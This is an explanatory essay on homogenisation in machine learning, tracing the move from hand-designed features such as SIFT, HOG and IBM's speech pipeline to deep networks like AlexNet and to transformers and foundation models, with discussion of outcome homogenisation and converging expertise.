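# Homogenisation in machine learning: from hand-built features to deep learning to transformers, and the expertise that deployment requires

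## What homogenisation means and where the idea of two waves comes from

In machine learning, programs get their behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. For a long time, researchers who worked on images, speech and text used largely separate tools, and a specialist in one area could not easily read the papers of another. Those tools have since become more alike. This development is called homogenisation, which means using the same methods, architectures or models across tasks that once had their own. Some authors prefer the word unification.

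Most of the vocabulary for discussing homogenisation comes from two publications. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report from Stanford University, describes the history of the field in three steps, each of which made another component of a system uniform. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes that history as two waves. The accounts overlap but do not fully match, and seeing where they differ requires some knowledge of the components.

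### How a machine learning system is put together

A program that labels a photograph "cat" or "dog" is a convenient example. People find the task easy, but until fairly recently computers could not do it well. In *Asirra* (2007), Elson, Douceur and colleagues proposed the task as a way for websites to keep out automated visitors. They reported that people could pick out the cats among twelve photographs 99.6% of the time, and estimated that computers would have a one in 54,000 chance of doing so, barring a major advance in machine vision.

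The builder of such a program begins with photographs that a person has already labelled. *Building powerful image classification models using very little data* (2016), a tutorial for the neural-network software Keras, uses 1,000 pictures of each animal for training and another 400 of each for checking. The check uses separate pictures because a program could memorise its training photographs, score perfectly on them, and still fail on new ones.

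A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. At the tutorial's size of 150 by 150 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, there are 67,500 numbers, and any single one carries almost no information about the animal. The older practice was therefore to compute more useful quantities from the raw data, such as the strength of edges in part of the image, and give those to the learning algorithm. These quantities are called features, and feature engineering is their design by people who know the data. In *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, Golle chose features of colour and texture, gave them to support vector machines (a learning method that looks for the widest gap between two classes), and told cats from dogs with 82.7% accuracy.

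The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns examples into a working model, and training is the running of that procedure. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, has a compact way of writing down what changes when a neural network does the job. Most other models have the form

f(x, w) = wᵀφ(x)

where x is the photograph, φ(x) is the list of its features and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The output is a weighted sum. Training finds w, while φ stays as somebody chose it beforehand. A neural network has the form

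f(x, w) = wᵀφ(x, v)

where v is a further, relatively large set of numbers that training also finds. The features themselves now come out of the data. When one model maps raw or lightly processed pixels all the way to the answer in this manner, the practice goes by the name of end-to-end learning.

Somebody still has to choose the network's architecture before training. The architecture is the fixed plan of which operations the network applies and how they connect. The tutorial uses a small convolutional network, which applies the same 3-by-3-pixel filters at every position in the image. Trained from scratch on the 2,000 photographs, without anyone designing features for fur, it gets about 80% of the held-back pictures right. That is close to Golle's figure, which came from a different sample.

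The last step is deployment, which means using the finished model where something depends on its answers, such as in an animal shelter that sorts incoming photographs. A shelter worker's knowledge of animals is domain expertise, which is knowledge of the subject rather than of machine learning.

### Inductive bias

Suppose every cat in the training photographs sits on a sofa and every dog stands on grass. The rule "sofa means cat" then fits the examples as well as a rule about ears and muzzles, so the photographs alone can't determine which rule to choose. The choice depends on an inductive bias, an assumption that makes a learning method prefer some solutions to others that fit the training data equally well. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) credits the idea to Mitchell (1980) and stresses that the preference is independent of the observed data. Some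 preferences are bad. In an example from Keras, a learner sees three lumberjacks and three sailors, notices that the only cap belongs to a lumberjack, and concludes that caps are a sign of lumberjacks.

A convolutional network has a strong, useful bias. It slides the same filters over the whole image, so it treats a cat's ear the same way wherever it appears. Wilson describes this as a hard constraint, imposed by taking a fully connected network, deleting most of the connections, and forcing many of the remaining weights to be equal. A soft bias would keep all the connections and add a penalty that grows as the weights depart from the convolutional pattern. Wilson favours soft biases because the data can outweigh them if images turn out to be less regular than expected.

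Goyal and Bengio's *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) argues from the no-free-lunch theorem that no learning method can do without bias, because any algorithm will generalise better on some distributions of data and worse on others. One method could still suit pictures, speech and molecules, since the theorem concerns an average over all possible datasets, and nearly all of those are patternless noise. Wilson argues that the data people actually meet tend to have short descriptions, that neural networks favour solutions with short descriptions too, and that one bias can therefore serve many fields.

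I find no flaw in that as an account of how a shared method is possible.

Homogenisation does not imply that the shared method is the best one for a particular job. *Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022) gives the usual rule of thumb that the less data a task has, the more knowledge of the task its model should contain from the start.

### Three steps

In the scheme of Bommasani and colleagues, machine learning, which rose within artificial intelligence from the 1990s, made the learning algorithm uniform. A generic procedure such as logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, could sort cats from dogs or spam from ordinary mail, but specialists still designed the features. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, then made the architecture uniform, since the same kind of network could take in raw data from many applications.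 Foundation models make the model itself uniform, since many applications start from the same trained weights.

The tutorial on cats and dogs shows this last step on a small scale. Its second experiment uses VGG16, a convolutional network already trained to recognise the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A small classifier trained on VGG16's features reaches 90 to 91% accuracy, against 80% for a network trained from scratch. Part of the reason, according to Keras, is that ImageNet includes breeds of cat and dog. A third experiment retrains the top layers of VGG16 on the new pictures, using very small weight updates. Training on broad data first is called pretraining, and adjusting the model afterwards with a smaller set of examples for one task is called fine-tuning.

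This kind of reuse was common well before 2021, but the cost of labels limited how much data anyone could use for pretraining. For Bommasani and colleagues, the change was self-supervised learning, where the training task comes from unlabelled data. BERT, a 2018 language model, learned by filling in missing words in sentences. After 2019, using BERT became the norm in language research, and by the time of their report nearly all leading language systems were adapted from BERT or one of a few similar models.

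The report pairs homogenisation with emergence, meaning behaviour that arises in training without anyone explicitly building it in. In machine learning, the way to perform a task emerges. In deep learning, the features also emerge, and in foundation models, so do abilities such as performing a new task from a plain-language description.

### From three steps to two waves

Fishman and Hancox-Li credit the Stanford report with identifying two waves of what they call unification, which is a fairly free reading of it. They leave out the 1990s and count deep learning as the first wave. Their second is the spread of the transformer, a 2017 architecture in which each element of the input draws on the others with learned weights. The report's history does include the transformer, but as an ingredient of foundation models and in a passage about research communities using similar transformer-based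 methods for text, images, speech, tables, proteins and molecules.

| Development | Bommasani and colleagues | Fishman and Hancox-Li |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | Learning algorithm becomes uniform | Not counted as a wave |
| Deep learning | Architecture becomes uniform; revival from about 2010 | First wave, around 2015 |
| Transformers in many fields | A beginning, noted outside the three steps | Second wave |
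| Foundation models, from the end of 2018 | Model itself becomes uniform | Related, but a separate concept |

The two-wave version has the advantage of not crediting early deep learning with a uniform architecture. Vision relied on convolutional networks, while language relied on recurrent ones, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. The fields shared a general approach, using layered networks to learn features from raw inputs, but they had no common architecture until the transformer. *Recent Breakthroughs in AI (Karpathy, Johnson et al, Feb 2021)*, a set of notes on a conversation held some months before the Stanford report, already records the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy describing separate fields that consolidated around neural networks and then around transformers. Wilson gives the same sequence in 2025 as common knowledge.

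The dates 2010 and 2015 mark different events. The revival of neural networks began to gain traction around 2010, and by around 2015, on Fishman and Hancox-Li's account, it had pushed other methods to the margins of research, at least in vision and language. Between those dates, Pierre Sermanet won a public contest to tell cats from dogs with a deep network that was 98.9% correct, as KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014) reported. The runner-up seems to have used features from a convolutional network as well. The winners had switched to deep learning before the field as a whole. Keras calculates that its own network, which was 80% correct, would have placed in the top 100 of 215 entrants, and jokingly guesses that at least 115 of them were not using deep learning.

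Fishman and Hancox-Li find two trends in both waves. The first is that general-purpose methods become alike. Deep learning displaced rivals such as boosting, which combines many weak rules into a strong one, and transformers narrowed the choice further to a single architecture. The second is "the convergence of the expertise required to deploy these methods". Golle needed an understanding of colour and texture, and a linguist building a parser needed grammar, but someone who trains a network end to end can do both jobs with much the same skills.

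Fields can share a method without needing the same expertise. Vision specialists and linguists both used logistic regression in the 1990s, but their expertise remained as different as before because each still wrote their own features. Much of the evidence for converging expertise also concerns people who build and study models, such as vision researchers who find that they can now read papers on language, rather than people who deploy models. The shelter still has to work out what photographs will arrive and which mistakes will do harm, and learned features do not solve that problem.

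### Foundation models and transformers

Under the Stanford definition, a foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The definition does not specify an architecture, whereas a transformer is defined by its architecture, whatever its training data or purpose. A transformer trained only on 2,000 photographs of cats and dogs is still a transformer, but it would be of little use as a base for other tasks.

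Fishman and Hancox-Li note that a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a short code and rebuild the input from it, could serve as a foundation model without being a transformer. Their example of a transformer that isn't a foundation model is AlphaFold, which its makers trained only to predict the structure of proteins. VGG16, a convolutional network that many people adapted to other tasks, is a borderline case. Whether it counts as a foundation model depends on how broad "broad data" has to be.

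The terms "foundation model" and "transformer" were easy to confuse because most of the foundation models known in 2021 were transformers. Schneider lists "transformer" as the model type that distinguishes foundation models from earlier deep learning. That was roughly accurate in 2022, but as a definition it combines two claims that could fail separately. Fishman and Hancox-Li think it possible, even likely, that a new architecture will displace the transformer. If that happened, everyone could still go on adapting a handful of large models.

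### Same methods, same models, same outcomes

Three animal shelters that sort photographs by computer could be homogenised in three senses, each a closer kind of sameness than the one before. They might share only a method, with each training some neural network end to end. They might share an architecture but train it separately on their own pictures. Or they might all install the same finished model from one vendor. Whether they misclassify the same animals is a separate question.

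The word has also been used for that last possibility. Blodgett and Madaio (2021), in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education*, point out in a footnote that the Stanford report uses "homogenization" for models and approaches in its opening section and for outcomes in its section on society. They worry about outcomes, namely that schools everywhere would end up with one style of teaching. Schneider extends the term to dependence on a few datasets and a few organisations, which concerns who holds power as much as technique.

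Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, separate cause from effect. Algorithmic monoculture is the state in which many decision-makers deploy the same system, or systems built from shared components. Outcome homogenisation is the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker, as when one applicant fails the automated screening at every employer. They measure it as a ratio:

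H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

If each shelter's program errs on 10% of photographs and the errors are independent, all three will err on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of them, and H is 1. If all three run the same model, they will all err on the same 10%, and H is 100. Each program's accuracy is the same in both cases.

The experiments only partly support the idea that shared parts produce shared failures. Across three datasets from research on algorithmic fairness, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same individuals more often than chance would predict. Results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model, and depended heavily on how the model was adapted. For both images and text, training only a simple classifier on the model's features produced more uniform failures than fine-tuning did. *Picking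 on the Same Person* dealt with measuring shared failures. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses the same terms to study how far training can keep individually accurate models from failing on the same cases. Outcomes can also be uniform without software, since hiring managers with the same prejudice will reject the same applicants.

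## Before 2012: hand-built features and a separate toolkit for each field

Around 2010, a pedestrian detector, a dictation program and a translation system often relied on the same few learning algorithms, but the stages before the algorithm differed in each case. Designing good features for images took quite different knowledge from designing them for speech.

### Images

An image classifier of the period described many small patches of a photograph, combined the descriptions into one long list of numbers, and passed the list to a learning algorithm.

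The best-known description of a patch was SIFT, the Scale Invariant Feature Transform. Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, wanted numbers that would stay nearly the same when the camera turned, moved closer or met different light. The procedure begins by blurring the photograph with Gaussian filters of increasing width σ and subtracting neighbouring versions:

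D(x, y, σ) = L(x, y, kσ) − L(x, y, σ)

Here L is the blurred photograph and k is the fixed ratio between one width and the next. A pixel becomes a candidate if its value of D is higher than those of all 26 neighbours, or lower than all of them. The neighbours are eight pixels in the same picture and nine in each of the pictures one step more and one step less blurred. The next stages discard unstable candidates and give each remaining one a direction, based on how brightness changes around it. The last stage records the brightness changes near the point, measured relative to its position, size and direction. The standard version uses a 4 by 4 grid of histograms with eight directions each, which gives a descriptor of 128 numbers. A photograph of 500 by 500 pixels yields about 2,000 descriptors.

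Lowe gives reasons for most of the design choices in SIFT. He cites proofs that, under reasonable assumptions, the Gaussian is the only suitable filter for a search across sizes. He then uses the heat diffusion equation to show that subtracting two Gaussians approximates the scale-normalised Laplacian, which had produced the most stable points in earlier comparisons. To settle many of the other choices, he rotated and shrank 32 pictures, added noise to them, and counted how many points the program found again. The pictures ranged from faces to aerial photographs, and the subject made almost no difference. The designer of SIFT therefore had to know signal processing and the geometry of viewpoints, but needed no knowledge of the subjects pictured. This expertise in images is a little different from the domain expertise of someone who works in an animal shelter.

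Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, covered the whole picture with a regular grid instead of searching for special points. Their method, HOG, takes a window of 64 by 128 pixels, about the shape of a standing person. At every pixel it computes the direction and strength of the change in brightness, using whichever colour channel changes most. The window divides into 8 × 16 cells of 8 by 8 pixels. Within a cell, each pixel votes for one of nine directions, and stronger changes count for more. Four neighbouring cells form a block, and each block overlaps the next by half, so there are 7 positions across and 15 down. The full description has

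7 × 15 blocks × 4 cells × 9 directions = 3,780 values.

A cell away from the border belongs to four blocks, so its histogram enters the list four times, each time rescaled to that block's contrast. Dalal and Triggs varied each stage of the computation and found that rescaling in overlapping blocks was important for good results, as were fine direction bins and fairly coarse cells. HOG separated people from background almost perfectly on MIT's existing pedestrian database, so Dalal and Triggs assembled a harder one, with over 1,800 annotated images of people. Only the last part of the detector was trained, a linear support vector machine with a threshold and one weight for each of the 3,780 values.

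A support vector machine needs a fixed number of inputs. HOG always produces a list of the same length, but the number of SIFT descriptors varies from one photograph to the next. The bag of visual words solved this by adapting a method from text retrieval. A clustering program sorted descriptors from many photographs into, say, 1,000 groups, called visual words. A new photograph then became a list of 1,000 counts, each the number of its descriptors that belonged to one group. The counts don't record where in the picture each descriptor came from.

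Fisher vectors kept more of the detail. They start from a Gaussian mixture, which models the cloud of descriptors as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, and record how the descriptors of one photograph differ from each cluster's average:

g_k = (1 / (T√w_k)) Σ_t γ_t(k) (x_t − μ_k) / σ_k

The photograph has T descriptors x_t. Cluster k has weight w_k, mean μ_k and spread σ_k, and γ_t(k) is the probability that descriptor t belongs to it. A second formula of the same kind compares the spreads. With 256 clusters and each descriptor reduced to 64 numbers, the two formulas give 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 values per photograph. Building this stage required more knowledge of statistics than of optics.

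Lowe expected future systems to "combine many feature types". For the next seven or eight years, strong entries to image contests often did this, using descriptors of shape, texture and colour together.

### Speech

Speech recognition had a clearer division of labour, because a formula separated the parts. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls how a group at IBM came to it in the 1970s:

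Ŵ = arg max P(A | W) P(W)

A is the recorded sound and W is a possible sequence of words. The recogniser looks for the sequence that makes the product largest. IBM named the first factor the acoustic model and the second the language model. The acoustic model gives the probability of the sound if someone spoke those words, and the language model gives the probability that someone would say them.

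By 2010 the sound usually entered the system as short-time spectral coefficients. Every hundredth of a second, the program took a slice of about 25 milliseconds and measured its energy in a series of frequency bands, which were narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones to imitate human hearing. It then took logarithms and applied a cosine transform, which reduced the result to about 13 numbers. Adding their first and second derivatives over time brought the total to 39. The people who designed these features knew acoustics and the physiology of the ear.

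The next component was a pronunciation dictionary, compiled by phoneticians. In Jelinek's example, "table" becomes T EI B L. A sound varies a good deal depending on its neighbours, so the IBM group gave each sound a separate model for every pair of neighbours. About 50 sounds give 50³ = 125,000 combinations, far too many to estimate, so the group used decision trees to merge contexts that behaved alike.

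Each combination had a hidden Markov model, a short chain of states that the speaker passes through and that cannot be observed directly. At each time step the speaker either stays in the same state or moves on, so the model can handle both slow and fast speech. A Gaussian mixture in each state gives the probability of the 39 numbers. Joining these models makes a model of a word, and joining word models makes a model of a sentence.

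For the language model, the group counted trigrams, which are runs of three words. IBM's Tangora system, which took dictation from people who paused between words, had a vocabulary of 5,000, so there were 125 billion possible trigrams and most never occurred in the training text. A plain count would give them a probability of zero, and the recogniser would then get the sentence wrong whenever somebody said one. IBM's first remedy was to mix in shorter runs:

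P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Each f is a relative frequency in the training text, and the weights λ add up to 1.

The remedy also weakens a well-known objection that the linguist Noam Chomsky made in 1957. He argued that any statistical model must treat two sentences that have never occurred as equally remote from English, even when only one is grammatical. In the obituary *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman (2010) calls the argument effective at the time but false as a claim about all statistical models. A model that can estimate the probability of things it has not seen can give two new sentences different probabilities.

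Many specialists came to think of this toolkit as permanent. Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, asked people at a leading speech workshop when most recognisers would have "completely abandoned" hidden Markov models. A little under half of the 222 attendees returned the 2003 form. Of these, 41% answered "never", and 47% said the same of models that count runs of words. The word "completely" may have pushed some people towards "never", but the others also expected the change to take many years. Their average dates were 2029 for hidden Markov models and 2022 for the word-counting models.

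### Text and translation

Programs that analysed text used feature templates. Suppose the task is to mark names in "Ms Lincoln flew to Lincoln", where the first Lincoln is a person and the second a city. One template might read "the previous word is ___ and this label is ___". A program fills the blanks with every combination in the training data, and a dozen templates can produce hundreds of thousands of features. Others might cover capital letters, word endings or a list of known cities. A conditional random field, a common model for such tasks, then scores a whole sequence of labels y for a sentence x:

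p(y | x) = exp( Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ fₖ(yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ, x, i) ) / Z(x)

The feature fₖ equals 1 if its pattern is present at position i and 0 otherwise, wₖ is its weight, and Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible labellings add up to 1. The weights were learned from data, but the templates had to be written by someone who knew which clues a language offers, and a set made for one language could need substantial rewriting for another. For example, word endings are a good guide to the grammar of a Russian sentence but are of little use in Chinese.

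Translation required a longer pipeline. A phrase-based system started from a large collection of sentences with their translations, and estimated which words corresponded to which. It used these links to extract pairs of phrases, where a phrase is any run of words, even one that is not a grammatical unit. It scored the pairs by how often they occurred, and added a language model to favour fluent output and another model for changes in word order. A small set of weights balanced the scores, and a search program assembled the translation. Engineers who knew the languages often prepared the text first, for example by splitting long German compounds so that the parts would match English words.

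### One set of algorithms, many sets of features

| | Images | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that people designed | SIFT, HOG | Spectral coefficients, pronunciation dictionary | Templates, word lists |
| Knowledge they needed | Signal processing, geometry of viewpoints | Acoustics, hearing, phonetics | Grammar of the language in question |
| What training supplied | Visual words, classifier weights | Gaussian mixtures, state transitions, trigram frequencies | Feature weights, phrase tables |

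The methods behind the bottom row of the table were used across fields. Support vector machines were used to classify pedestrians, news articles, and the cats and dogs in Golle's experiment. Boosting, which trains each new rule to focus on the examples that earlier rules got wrong, found faces in photographs and sorted documents by topic, and is still commonly used for tables of data. Gaussian mixtures modelled both slices of sound and image patches. Lalit Bahl and Robert Mercer of IBM's speech group used hidden Markov models to label parts of speech as early as 1976. This reuse is what Bommasani and colleagues mean when they say that machine learning had already made the algorithm uniform. A student who had trained a support vector machine on word counts could use the same software to train one on HOG values, but wouldn't have known how to design HOG itself.

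Neural networks were available too, and most people in vision and language preferred other methods. One reason was that training a support vector machine is a convex problem. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ wᵀφ(xᵢ))

where φ(xᵢ) is the feature list of example i, yᵢ is +1 or −1 for its class, and C sets the price of mistakes. The graph of this function has a single valley, so two people with the same data and features get the same answer. A network with hidden layers has many valleys, and the result can depend on the random numbers it starts from.

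Support vector machines also had better theory, which gave bounds on their error for new examples. These bounds depended on the width of the gap between the classes and not directly on the number of features, which was reassuring when a system had 3,780 features and fewer than 2,000 pictures of people. Support vector machines belong to a family called kernel methods, which can also draw curved boundaries by comparing examples in pairs. This takes a table of 4 million comparisons for 2,000 photographs, and would take about 1.4 trillion for the 1.2 million photographs of the ImageNet contest, so the method suited small collections much better than large ones.

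Convexity seems to explain less than people often claimed. Training Gaussian mixtures and hidden Markov models can also end at a poor local optimum, yet speech researchers relied on both for decades. And the guarantee of a global optimum covers only the weights w. People chose the features φ by trial and error over many years, with no proof that they had found the best ones.

Habit and taste probably mattered too. A vision researcher interviewed for *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) remembered colleagues who felt they had to explain every step and have an "understanding of the features", and gave this as the reason for their dismay when a deep network won the ImageNet contest in 2012. This is one anonymous recollection from six years after the event. The paper's publication counts also show that work on neural networks had overtaken work on symbolic artificial intelligence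 in scientific influence by the mid-1990s, which makes it harder to call the method forgotten. However, the comparison was with expert systems and logic programming, so it doesn't show how neural networks compared with support vector machines.

### Jelinek and the linguists

Speech recognition had already come to rely less on hand-written expertise. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter arguing that a general dictation machine would need a native speaker's knowledge of the language, and that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". According to Liberman, most American researchers then turned to small problems or left the field. IBM still began work on continuous speech in 1972. Frederick Jelinek, who soon took charge of the group, says IBM worried that customers would one day have enough computing power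 and hoped that speech recognition would use more.

IBM's management assumed that the group would need linguists and lent it three, Fred Damerau, Stan Petrick and Jane Robinson. Jelinek and Bahl had written their doctoral theses on information theory, and they treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. Most teams in a parallel government programme matched sounds to templates and wrote rules by hand. Dragon, the one exception, used hidden Markov models, and Jelinek, who was not a neutral judge, considered it the best system in the programme.

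Around 1978, the IBM group moved from artificial sentences to real office correspondence, which required a model of English. Petrick had said, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar", but he never wrote one. The group counted trigrams instead, and the three linguists returned to their old department.

Jelinek later became famous for saying that firing linguists improves speech recognition, though the exact wording and date are uncertain. In Moore's version, Jelinek told a 1985 workshop that the system got better "every time we fire a phonetician/linguist". An online quotation collection, *Fred Jelinek*, cites a textbook by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin for a milder version that Jelinek remembered: "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". That version dates from a December 1988 workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania, but is missing from the published proceedings.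 *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics* (Cox, 2010) notes that Jelinek's slides for a 2004 lecture also appear to name a 1988 talk as the source. A blog post on Jelinek's death, *very sad news* (2010), lists a 1996 article in which he discussed the remark's origin.

The 1988 date has better support because it comes from Jelinek, though he may have said something similar twice. "Leaves" also fits the history better than "fire", at least for the three linguists on loan. The remark is good evidence of an attitude but poor evidence about the value of linguistics, because none of these accounts gives a recognition rate before and after a departure, and around 1978 the group was changing its task, its language model and its staff at the same time.

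The group also kept trying to use grammar. Its members were "sure", in Jelinek's own ironic quotation marks, that a grammatical model would beat trigrams, but adding parts of speech to the language model did not help. In 1987 they commissioned the University of Lancaster to produce a large collection of English sentences marked with their grammatical structure, and asked for quantity even if quality suffered somewhat. They wanted intelligent native speakers to do the marking because they expected the errors of non-experts to cancel out. Jelinek describes the annotators as "Lancaster housewives led by a high school drop-out". Linguists had designed the earlier Lancaster collection that gave IBM the idea, and the pronunciation dictionary still drew on phoneticians' knowledge, so the work of these experts had moved from writing rules to deciding what the data should contain.

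The group's skills also applied to translation. When it began working on translation from French in 1987, none of its members spoke the language, and several took a two-week course. The group reused its speech formula with different variables, and its data were the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French. An anonymous reviewer rejected the first results in 1988 with the comment "The crude force of computers is not science." Two decades later, statistical translation was the standard method. This is an early case of what Fishman and Hancox-Li call converging expertise, though it involved only a handful of information theorists, and other people still had to build dictionaries and annotate sentences.

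The fields also came to share a way of comparing methods. From 1986 the American defence research agency DARPA gave competing speech teams the same training data, test and automatic scoring. The practice grew out of the way Jelinek's group worked. Many researchers complained at first that it felt like a return to kindergarten. Liberman credits it with decades of small improvements that added up, and with lowering the barriers to entry. Newcomers could now find out how their approach compared with the specialists' without first persuading them that it was sound.

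## 2012 to 2016: deep networks learn the features

A shared test of this kind brought neural networks back into computer vision. In 2012, three University of Toronto researchers entered a convolutional network in the annual ImageNet contest and beat the systems built on hand-designed features by a wide margin. Speech researchers had seen similar gains a year earlier, and language researchers followed over the next few years. Little of the method was new, as Yann LeCun had trained convolutional networks to read handwritten postcodes at Bell Labs in 1989.

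### How training produces features

A neural network that classifies photographs is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below, applies a simple function to it, and passes the result up. The last layer has one unit per category and turns its sums into probabilities. The weights start out random, so the probabilities are meaningless at first.

To improve them, the training program needs to know for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. Backpropagation computes this for all the weights in one sweep. Thome and Wolf (2023), in *Histoire des réseaux de neurones et du deep learning*, give the rule in two lines:

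∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = (∂L/∂aⱼ) zᵢ

∂L/∂aⱼ = h′(aⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼ (∂L/∂aₖ)

L is the error on the current examples, aⱼ is the weighted sum at unit j, zᵢ is the output of unit i in the layer below, and wⱼᵢ is the weight between them. The units k are those in the layer above. The calculation starts at the top layer. If the photograph shows a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.3, the derivative at that unit is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so a larger sum there would reduce the error. The program then uses the second line to calculate the derivatives for the lower layers, one layer at a time. Finally, it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process with new photographs.

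The network learns to detect edges without being programmed to. If a filter in the first layer happens to respond slightly to edges, it gives the layers above useful information, so the next training steps strengthen that response. The layers above adjust at the same time to the first layer's output. After enough steps, the first layer of the Toronto network contained filters for edges at many angles, fine and coarse stripes, and blobs of colour. These are similar to the features that SIFT and HOG were designed to measure.

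Later layers are harder to interpret. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, ran about 10 million image regions through a similar network and looked at which regions most strongly activated individual units in the last convolutional layer. Some units responded to people or text, and others to dot arrays or shiny reflections. The network learned to detect dot arrays and reflections, which nobody had labelled in the training data, because they helped to separate the labelled categories.

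### What the data and the processors contributed

Backpropagation and convolution were available in the 1980s, but the breakthrough took until 2012, partly because there was too little data. LeCun's early postcode collection had 9,298 digits. Hand-designed features and support vector machines worked well at that scale, which left networks little room to show an advantage. A vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues remembered LeCun visiting the lab with a ten-layer network that did no better than the usual methods, and explaining that there was not enough data. The researcher told this story in 2018, after deep networks had succeeded, so hindsight may have shaped it.

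Neural networks did well on some narrow tasks before 2012. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a history by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, reports that a convolutional network set a record on handwritten digits in 2003, with an error of 0.4%. Its training set included distorted copies of the digits, an easy way to get more data.

ImageNet supplied far more data, with over 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled the photographs by hand. The contest used 1.2 million of them for training.

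The other part is computing power. Training consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and graphics processors (GPUs), built for video games, do many such operations at once. According to Cardon and colleagues, one implementation from 2009 trained networks up to 70 times faster than before. The Toronto network took five to six days to train on two GPUs. On hardware 70 times slower, six days would become more than a year, which is too slow to try many designs.

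### The 2012 ImageNet contest

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winning network, now called AlexNet after its first author. It has eight layers with trained weights. The first five are convolutional, and in the last three every unit receives input from the whole layer below. The only preprocessing was to scale each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and subtract the average value of each pixel over the training set.

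AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. Each filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, so the layer has 34,848. It applies the same filters across the whole picture to produce 290,400 outputs. Without this weight sharing, each output would have its own 363 weights, and the layer would need 105 million, about 3,000 times as many. The whole network still has 60 million parameters, most of them in the first of its three fully connected layers.

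A second choice made training faster. Earlier networks often used h(a) = tanh(a), which flattens out for large positive or negative sums, so h′ is close to zero there. Backpropagation multiplies by h′ at every layer, so the lower layers can end up with almost no signal. Following earlier work by Nair and Hinton, the Toronto group used h(a) = max(0, a), whose derivative is 1 for any positive sum. In a test on small pictures, a four-layer network with this function reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with tanh.

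With so many parameters, the network could have memorised its training set. A label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, far fewer than the number of weights. The group reduced the risk of memorisation in two main ways. The first, called dropout, set the output of each unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half during training, so that no unit could rely on particular others. The second altered the photographs at random by cropping them, mirroring them and shifting their colours. Cropping and mirroring alone made the training set 2,048 times larger, although the copies were very similar to one another.

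Lowe had designed SIFT's descriptors to reduce the effect of changes in lighting, which do not change what an object is. The Toronto group put the same knowledge into the training examples by shifting their colours, and let the network learn to ignore the difference. Some expertise in images was still needed to choose these alterations and to design the convolutional network.

Entrants could name five categories per photograph, and the contest counted an error if the correct one was not among them. Krizhevsky and colleagues report several versions:

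| Entry | Error |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% |
| One network with an extra layer, pretrained on 15 million ImageNet photographs | 16.6% |
| Average of two pretrained networks and the other five | 15.3% |
| Runner-up, an average of several classifiers using Fisher vectors | 26.2% |

Averaging several networks and training on extra data both contributed to the 15.3% error that most accounts quote. A single network without the extra data still beat the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers, by eight percentage points. The network had a similar advantage on the 2010 photographs, where its error was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published result with Fisher vectors.

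### How vision researchers reacted

Cardon and colleagues open their history with one researcher's memory of the October 2012 workshop where Alex Krizhevsky presented the result. The researcher recalled the field's leading figures objecting that such a method could not work for object recognition. When somebody asked a question about invariance that Krizhevsky didn't understand, LeCun answered it from the back of the room. Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, then asked LeCun whether the models really differed from those of the 1980s. LeCun replied that "they're exactly the same and we won all the competitions with them".

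The account is vivid but unreliable on details. The researcher gives the winning error as 17% and the next best as 27.03%, and remembers 100 million parameters instead of 60 million. The 17% may be a mix-up with the 2010 photographs. LeCun's reply, if accurate, also leaves out the new activation function, dropout and the use of graphics processors. The heated argument itself is more certain, because Girshick and colleagues described it within about a year. They write that people at the workshop "vigorously debated" the result, mainly whether success at naming a photograph would carry over to finding the objects in it.

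In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the winners recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They argue that hand-engineering by a domain expert does not scale as well as a general learning procedure with enough data and computation, a position that the computer scientist Richard Sutton later made famous. They also credit researchers in the field with changing their minds within "the next year or two", and name Li's dataset as the essential missing ingredient.

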